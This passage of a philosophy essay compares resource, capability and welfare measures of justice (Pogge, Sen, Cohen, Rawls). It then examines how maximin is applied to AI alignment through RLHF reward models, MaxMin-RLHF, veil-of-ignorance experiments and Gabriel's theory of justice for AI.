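Pogge thinks that Sen exaggerates how much a measure of resources has to ignore. Sen lists five reasons why people with the same income may be unequally advantaged, and Pogge argues that his own side can accept most of them:

1. **Distribution within the family.** If girls get less of the family's food and money than boys, they have fewer resources, and a measure applied to individuals will reflect this.
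2. **Social customs.** People may need more money to take part in the life of a rich community, so we can measure incomes relative to those of others.
3. **Social conditions.** Crime makes people's basic liberties less secure, and pollution reduces the public goods available to them.
4. **Climate.** A job in Alaska that pays $910 a month may be worse than one in San Diego that pays $900, because it requires a heavy coat and more heating. We can subtract these costs, as we would subtract the cost of a uniform.
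5. **Personal differences.** Women need more food when they are pregnant or breastfeeding, but a measure of resources can recognise that the food is for the child as well.

Pogge admits that Rawls overlooked the cost of living in a cold climate. He also accepts that institutions can be covertly biased against people who have difficulty walking, and that both sides should oppose this. A town hall with stairs but no ramp may be an example. The two sides still disagree about whether people should receive extra resources because nature has left them less able to use the ones they have. Pogge thinks they should not, and he measures resources by the standard needs of human beings.

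Sen argues that wanting people to have equitable opportunities to pursue their aims is in tension with equalising only the means. Pogge disagrees, and imagines two workers who do the same work for the same pay, one of whom can do less with his money. Pogge argues that we may value money only for what people can do with it and still think it unfair to tax the two differently. He adds that Sen's argument would also count against equalising capabilities, since being able to move about is itself mostly a means to other things.

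Pogge also does not think that people should have equal capabilities just because disabilities are unchosen. Ann can say that it is not her fault that she can do less with 44 units than Bo can. But Bo can say that it is not his fault either, so he should not have to give up part of his income. According to Pogge, Ann assumes that people should have equal capabilities and Bo assumes that they should have equal resources, so we cannot use either complaint to decide which assumption is right.

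The complaints are symmetrical in this sense, but not equally strong. If Bo gives up 11 units, he can still do as much as Ann, but if he keeps them, she can do only half as much as he can. To favour Bo's complaint, we need a reason to think his claim to an equal income matters more than her ability to lead an ordinary life.

Pogge also worries about how society describes the people it compensates. He argues that women in most of the world suffer from unequal rights, pay and opportunities, not from a natural disadvantage that needs compensation. A demand for equal treatment is therefore stronger if it doesn't suggest that they are less well endowed than men. The argument is persuasive for women but less helpful to Ann, whose problem would remain if everyone treated her equally.

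Rawls can't easily adopt Pogge's defence. As Pogge observes, the parties in the original position want the people they represent to succeed in their aims, and success depends on health and talent as well as resources. Since the parties don't know whom they represent, they would want to ensure that nobody has both a poor natural endowment and few resources. They would therefore choose a principle that compensates people like Ann. Pogge calls this a powerful argument, and he can resist it only because he rejects the original position.

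The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Ingrid Robeyns brought the two sides together in the essay collection *Measuring Justice* (2010), which includes a version of Pogge's critique. The collection narrowed the dispute but didn't settle it. Both sides can reject average income as a measure of justice and object to discrimination against disabled people, but they still disagree about compensation for natural differences and whether a public measure of capability would be workable.

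### Cohen's alternative

Cohen agreed with Sen that we should look at what goods do for people, and not just at the goods themselves or the utility they produce. He called this "midfare" because it comes between goods and utility, as a person's level of nutrition comes between her food supply and her enjoyment of eating. But in his own essay *Equality of What?*, Cohen objected that "capability" is a misleading name for midfare, because food nourishes a baby even though the baby exercises no ability to obtain it.

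As Lowry explains, Sen says that people "achieve" a functioning even when others bring it about for them, so a well-fed baby achieves the functioning of being well nourished. This usage covers the baby's case, but it makes it less clear that capability is a kind of freedom. *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* defends the role of freedom in Sen's approach against Cohen's criticism.

Cohen thought that midfare was not enough either. In his 1989 article on the currency of egalitarian justice, he used two examples to show that egalitarians care about more than one kind of disadvantage. Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, is happy, but egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without first asking how happy he is. Another man can move his arms better than most people, but suffers severe pain afterwards, which only an expensive medicine can prevent. Cohen argued that egalitarians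 would pay for the medicine too, because of the man's pain rather than any inability to move his arms.

Cohen therefore proposed equal access to advantage, which includes resources, midfare and welfare. Robeyns (2015), in *On Cohen's "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice"*, credits him with strong arguments against looking only at resources. Sen could answer the second example by counting freedom from pain as a functioning. But Cohen, unlike Sen, would give Cy a claim to help if Cy could not reasonably have avoided acquiring his taste for wine. Cohen's view also makes the weighting problem harder, because we must decide how much welfare makes up for a loss of mobility or income.

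### Weighing capabilities

Sen acknowledged in 1979 that capabilities raise an indexing problem much like the one for primary goods. He suggested that we could rank some combinations of capabilities using broadly shared preferences. For the rest, we would need established conventions about what matters more, and these conventions vary between societies.

This is enough to show that Ann is worse off than Bo when each has an income of 44, because he can do everything she can and more. It may not show how much extra income she should get. The figure of 66 depends on the assumption that money can fully make up for her illness. If Ann cannot walk and no equipment fully makes up for this, then with 66 units she might afford a better flat than Bo but still be less able to get about. We can't say who is worse off in that case without deciding how much a better flat is worth compared with being able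 to walk.

Counting options does not avoid this problem either. Lowry explains that Sen rejects this method because a few valuable options may give someone more freedom than many worthless ones. A government would need one public ranking of functionings for everyone, since Sen thinks it impossible to compare people's well-being by two sets of values at once. People who would rank the functionings differently could then complain, as Jon could about an index of goods that used Ida's weights. Sen's intersection approach does not solve this, because it can conflict with the Pareto principle for capabilities as well as for goods.

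The measure will miss a group's disadvantage if it affects only functionings that are not on the list, which Lowry regards as a reason to prefer a longer list. But every addition requires another judgement about relative importance. Officials also cannot directly observe what people could have done, so Lowry suggests comparing groups. If disabled people are much less likely than others to achieve some valuable functioning, this suggests that something is preventing them, and the government should consider whether to act.

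Sen does not give a definitive list of valuable capabilities and leaves the choice to public discussion and reflection. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that this procedure does not avoid perfectionism because it already depends on perfectionist assumptions. Rawls also leaves the details of his index to later public decisions, so he cannot object to Sen's reliance on public judgement as such. But Rawls's citizens only have to agree on how much income a unit of authority is worth, whereas Sen's must also agree on the value of being able to walk, read or visit friends.

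## Maximin in AI systems and what it measures

Most AI researchers who apply maximin measure how well off people are with scores inferred from people's choices between a model's answers, rather than with a list of goods or capabilities. People then don't have to agree on what reading or walking is worth, because each group's scores come from its own choices. But these choices don't show which group is worse off, and we need to know that to apply maximin.

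### Learning scores from choices

Developers first train a language model to predict text. To improve its answers, they show people called annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. From these choices they fit a reward model, a function that gives each answer a numerical score r. In the usual choice model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952, the probability that someone chooses answer A over answer B is

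1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability that A is chosen over B is 50% if they have the same score, 73% if A leads by 1, and 88% if A leads by 2. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they call a model's way of answering its policy.

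When annotators disagree, a single reward model combines their preferences. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that, with enough data, the model ranks answers as a Borda count would, by the probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random alternative. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a cheerful film review to a short one, and 20% prefer the short one. The cheerful review then scores about 1.4 higher, and a policy trained to raise the score will tend to write cheerful reviews at any length. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a policy trained on the pooled choices of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule for combining preferences rather than society's preferences.

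### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed fitting a separate reward model for each group and then raising the lowest score. Let Fᵤ(π) be the average score that group u's reward model gives to the answers of policy π. They choose π to maximise

minᵤ Fᵤ(π) − βD(π, π₀)

where D measures how far π has moved from the original policy π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group counts as worst off. In each round of training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the policy to raise it.

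This is utility maximin applied to groups. Chakraborty and colleagues take the rule from social choice theory, citing Sen for the idea that society should maximise the minimum utility. Their algorithm forms the groups by assigning each annotator to whichever reward model best predicts that person's choices, refitting the models, and repeating. The groups are therefore based on shared preferences rather than social class, so a surgeon and a cleaner who both like short answers would end up in the same group.

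The small MaxMin-RLHF experiment used film reviews and GPT-2, an early language model. The choices of the majority group (80%) came from a sentiment classifier that favoured positive reviews, and those of the minority group (20%) came from a rule that favoured shorter ones. Training on the pooled choices produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

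In the larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators with different preferences, and the language model was Tulu2-7B. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the larger group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, below the 50% expected by chance.

Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model's answer over the original model's. They did this for three pairs of groups:

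| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ratio 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

Because the simulated users who trained the two reward models were evenly divided between the groups, the middle column is a fairer comparison than the last one, which makes the method look very good. Compared with the middle column, the method gains 8 points for one group and 3 points or less for the other five, on a test of only 50 prompts.

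Later work found that the method does badly when the group with the lowest score is also small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority did roughly as well as the majority only when its share reached about 20%. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's choices, so small groups have the least accurate scores, yet they are often the ones researchers hope maximin will protect. Mukherjee and colleagues instead learn features of answers from everyone's choices, and use each group's own choices only to decide how much weight it gives each feature. This raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF.

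Another problem, according to *APPA* (2026), is that a strict maximin rule ignores every group's score except the lowest, so training may stall once that group improves. The paper proposes giving every group some weight, and more to those the model has served badly so far.

### Adding a constant

All these methods compare one group's scores with another's. Suppose group 1's reward model gives policies P and Q average scores of 1 and 2, and group 2's gives them 3 and 1.5. Maximin selects Q, because its lowest score is 1.5 and P's is 1. If 2 is added to every score from group 1's model, maximin selects P instead, because P's lowest score is now 3 and Q's is still 1.5. But the model predicts the same choices as before, because the probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores.

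| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| P, after adding 2 for group 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q, after adding 2 for group 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

No amount of such data can show which version is right. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), even a method that also uses information about the strength of each preference can identify scores only up to such a shift.

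The average favours P in both versions because a utilitarian needs to compare only gains and losses. The usual choice model gives these a common unit, since a lead of 1 always means a 73% chance of being chosen. But it has no common zero, so it can't be used to compare levels, which maximin requires. Someone who accepted d'Aspremont and Gevers's axioms and had only this evidence would have to be a utilitarian.

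Even the common unit depends on the assumption that everyone chooses equally carefully. If group 1's annotators rush, their choices will be closer to 50–50, and the gaps between their scores will shrink as if they cared less about the answers.

Rawls accepted formal uses of maximin in economics, but a learned reward lacks the comparable levels they need, unless someone supplies them by assumption.

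Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem that arises when each annotator makes only one choice. If two answers each win half the time, the annotators may all be indifferent, or half may strongly favour each answer. An egalitarian may want to treat these cases differently, but the data are the same. Under some conditions, two choices per annotator are enough to identify the kinds of preference and how common each is. The levels of utility must still come from those conditions, because further choices also depend only on differences in utility.

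### Where researchers put the zero

One way to fix the levels is to assume that a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that groups differ only in their weights. Mukherjee and colleagues make this assumption. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) also make it in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, and add the same constant to everyone's scores. They point out that the constant cancels out of every comparison, but that changing it may change which policy is best.

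This happens with Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' scores together. With the original scores, P and Q tie at 3. If we add 1 to all four scores, P wins by 8 to 7.5, and if we subtract 0.5 from them, Q wins by 1.5 to 1.25. Adding the same constant to every group's score doesn't change which option maximin picks, but maximin does rely on the assumption that the constant is the same for every group.

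That assumption is harder to defend than it looks, because a group's score can depend on where we start counting a feature. Suppose one feature is length, and a group that likes short answers loses 0.01 points for every word. A 200-word answer then lowers its score by 2 points. If we instead record length as the number of words minus 100, the same answer lowers its score by only 1 point. The predicted choices stay the same, and so do the scores of a group that doesn't care about length, but the group that likes short answers now appears 1 point better off.

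Another convention is to put everyone's scores between 0 and 1. Zhong and colleagues give an example with three answers. Half the population scores A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half scores them at 0, ½ and 1. The three answers are tied in the pooled choices, but maximin selects the compromise, B. This attractive result depends on the convention. If we added 1 to the first group's scores, maximin would select C, the other group's favourite.

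Scoring each group's worst answer 0 and its best answer 1 treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. Someone who slightly prefers short reviews and someone with dyslexia who can hardly read long ones would both score a short review 1 and a long one 0.

The ranking can also depend on an option that nobody wants. Suppose group 2 scores a third policy, S, at 0. If group 1 scores S at 0.5, P's lowest rescaled score is 0.33 and Q's is 0.5, so maximin selects Q. If group 1 instead scores S at −2 and no other score changes, P's lowest rescaled score is 0.75 and Q's is still 0.5, so maximin selects P.

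Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, also assume utilities between 0 and 1, but they compare each group's result with its own best option. A group's "distortion" is the average utility it would get from the best single way of answering all its members, divided by the average utility it actually gets. A distortion of 1.25 means the best option would give the group 25% more utility. Their algorithm can give different answers to members of different groups, and a person may belong to several groups.

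The algorithm was tested on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped by characteristics such as age, gender and knowledge of coffee. It received only one simulated choice per person, and the ratings were used to measure its performance. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 when a standard method learned one policy for everyone and 1.12 when a coffee was chosen at random. The standard method therefore left the worst-served group further from its best option than random choice did.

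This measure does not reward people for rating harshly, because a group's distortion stays the same if it halves all its ratings. However, it identifies the worst off in an odd way. Suppose one group gets a utility of 0.4, which is the best it could have, and another gets 0.75 when it could have had 0.9. The first group has a distortion of 1 and the second has 1.2, so the second counts as worse served although it has nearly twice as much utility. A group that none of the available answers suits still counts as well served if it gets the best of them.

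We could also measure each group's gain over the original model, as Chakraborty and colleagues do when they report win rates. The constants then cancel. But this treats the original model as a fair starting point, and it may already have suited some groups much better than others. Rawls has to defend equal division as a starting point for a similar reason, but equal division is much easier to defend than the way a company's model happened to behave before training.

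Brodkey and colleagues describe a method by Latham and Moharrami (2026) that instead maximises the target population's welfare while guaranteeing protected groups a specified minimum. It resembles restricted utility, which Otsuka discusses as a rival to the difference principle. The method still needs welfare levels that can be compared across groups, because someone has to decide that a given score is high enough for each group.

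### Equal accuracy

Several methods that aim at fairness between groups don't try to equalise or raise scores. Brodkey and colleagues discuss Group Robust Preference Optimization, a 2024 method that minimises the largest training loss of any group. A group's loss is roughly how badly the policy fits that group's recorded choices. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) requires a reward model to predict the choices of different demographic groups equally well.

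Adding a constant to a group's scores doesn't affect these measures, so they avoid the problem with P and Q. But they record how well the system captures what a group wants, not how much of it the group gets. Even if a reward model predicted everyone's choices perfectly, developers could use it to train a policy that serves only the majority. The group with the largest loss also may not be the worst off. Its loss may be large because its members disagree among themselves, so no policy could fit their choices well.

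### Counting trees

Other studies use a quantity that anyone can count. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked 2,508 people in five online studies to choose a principle for an AI assistant. Each participant was in a group of four and earned a bonus for every tree they harvested. Group members worked in separate fields, some much denser than others. The assistant could either "collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping in the dense fields, or collect trees for the players most disadvantaged at the start. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance.

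| Study | Design | Participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written description of the harvest | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Real-time game with an avatar | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant difference |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. The estimate from study 1 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide. In study 5, charts of the harvests were not enough to produce the effect, which suggests that it depends partly on describing the principles in words.

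Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In study 2, some people had chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. People who had chosen the largest harvest were no more likely to keep that choice if they had made it behind the veil (29% against 33%).

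Participants' explanations also offer some support for Rawls's claim that the difference principle doesn't depend on a fear of risk. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. But they explained their choices afterwards, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

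The experiment comes closer to index maximin than MaxMin-RLHF does, because it compares people by a single good and ignores how much they enjoy it. It doesn't show that people prefer this measure to utility, since every tree earned the same bonus for everyone. To test this, the experimenters could have told participants that one player needed two trees to buy what the others could buy with one. They also offered only two principles, whereas earlier experiments on income distribution found support for mixed principles that guarantee a minimum and then maximise the total.

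Researchers have also asked language models to divide goods themselves. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), models allocating a society's resources strongly favoured the largest total, often producing severe inequality. Persuasion could easily change their allocations. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how people and older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, divided indivisible items. They differed mainly in their attitude to equitability, the principle that each person should value their own share about as much as others value theirs. Claude sometimes gave each person the one item that person valued most and discarded the rest. Maximin is easy to apply to utility in these tests because the experimenters decide what each item is worth to each person.

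### Gabriel's application of Rawls

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the difference principle to AI systems that help decide who gets bail, welfare payments, housing or a loan. When such a system affects the distribution of benefits and burdens, he says we should ask whether it does as much as possible for the least advantaged. Like Rawls, he measures their position by primary goods such as income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect.

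This standard is demanding. A lender might replace its staff with an algorithm that makes slightly more loans to poor applicants and far more to rich ones. Both groups gain, but Gabriel would compare the algorithm with other possible designs as well as the old procedure. If another design would do more for the poor, the lender's practice may not be fully legitimate.

Gabriel also denies that a government can always put things right later through taxes. A man whom an algorithm wrongly flags as a likely benefit cheat may eventually receive his money, but the payment doesn't undo the investigation or the insult. If self-respect is one of the goods that count, the design of the system matters as well as the final distribution of income.

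Gabriel tests AI systems against equal liberty and fair equality of opportunity as well as the difference principle. He suggests adding a right to privacy to the basic liberties because of what AI systems can infer about people. He also argues that developers must be able to justify these systems publicly, which requires testing them beforehand and explaining in ordinary language how they perform. Neither a reward model nor a list of primary goods is enough to justify a system publicly if nobody outside the company can check the results.

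He doesn't say how to weigh the primary goods against each other. For example, a welfare system that pays people sooner but subjects them to more surveillance may raise their income but damage their self-respect. He raises the right question about such systems, but his proposal is still far from specific enough for an engineer to maximise.

### Scores or goods?

The best argument for learned scores is that they are based on people's own preferences. If one group wants short answers and another wants detailed ones, it would be strange to train a model on an official view of how long answers should be. Kaplow's objection to Rawls also applies here, since a developer who maximised an index of goods might choose a model that everybody likes less.

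Suppose the index counts only how many questions a day each person may ask. It would rank a service that allows 30 questions above a more accurate one that allows 20, even if all users prefer the second. We could add accuracy to the index, but we would then have to weight it, and users who disagree about the weight could end up in the position of Ida and Jon.

But the scores are only as reliable as the choices they are based on. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some choices express stable preferences, some express weak preferences formed while answering, and some express no preference. Someone paid to compare two accounts of a tax rule she has never heard of will still pick one, but respect for what she wants gives us little reason to defer to that choice.

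Scores can also favour people with demanding tastes. Suppose one group is content with any correct answer, while another is unhappy unless the answer is also witty. If we have somehow made the two groups' scores comparable, so that they reflect this difference, training with maximin will make the model witty. The example of Cy's wine raises the same problem. Rawls would say the second group should adjust its expectations, and in this case I think most people would agree with him.

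People who expect too little pose the opposite problem. Speakers of a language that the model handles badly may be so used to poor answers that they give a passable one full marks. A rule that prioritises the group with the lowest score would then miss them, much as Sen warned that a utility measure can miss people who have adapted to deprivation. Asking them to choose between two answers helps a little, since they can still tell which is better, but their choices don't show that both are worse than the answers speakers of other languages get. Counting errors in each language would show that difference.

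So a developer can use both kinds of measure without contradiction. A group's choices are good evidence of which answer suits it. To find out which group the model serves worst, I would rather measure errors, cost and access, because anyone can check them and nobody has to guess the zero point on a group's utility scale.

### Does the difference principle apply to a model's answers?

Rawls offered primary goods as a measure only for the basic structure of society, and whether a film review should be cheerful or short is not a question about that structure. A company therefore can't justify preferring index maximin for its chatbot just by citing Rawls, nor does it necessarily misapply him if it uses utility maximin.

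Other uses of the same model may fall within Rawls's theory. Gabriel argues that AI systems belong to the basic structure when they help to maintain fair background conditions over time and have a profound effect on people's prospects. He thinks systems for credit and welfare meet both conditions. Search engines and recommendation systems influence what people believe and want, so they may well meet the second condition, but he is unsure about the first. He adds that AI systems outside the basic structure must still not undermine just institutions.

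Philosophers also disagree about whether private companies belong to the basic structure. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that some include only institutions that the law can force people to obey, while others include any institution whose effects are profound enough. On the first view, a company's chatbot is outside the basic structure however many people rely on it. On the second, the chatbot could become part of the basic structure as people begin to depend on it for work, education or dealings with the state.

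Choosing a measure for each use therefore makes more sense than choosing one for each model. If a housing office uses a language model to rank applicants, what matters is who gets a home, and it hardly matters which group prefers the wording of the letters. If the same model writes film reviews, readers' preferences are almost the only thing to measure.

In that second case, maximin may be unnecessary too. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm gives different answers to different groups, so people who like short reviews don't have to compete with people who like cheerful ones. Halpern and colleagues note, however, that a model that adapts to each user may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. The groups also still compete for the developer's effort. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes dividing a limited supply of human feedback using a welfare function that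 depends on how good the feedback is for each type of user. That feedback is a real resource to share out, but a company dividing its annotation budget is more like the aid worker with her blankets than a legislature writing tax law, and Rawls left that kind of allocation to other principles.
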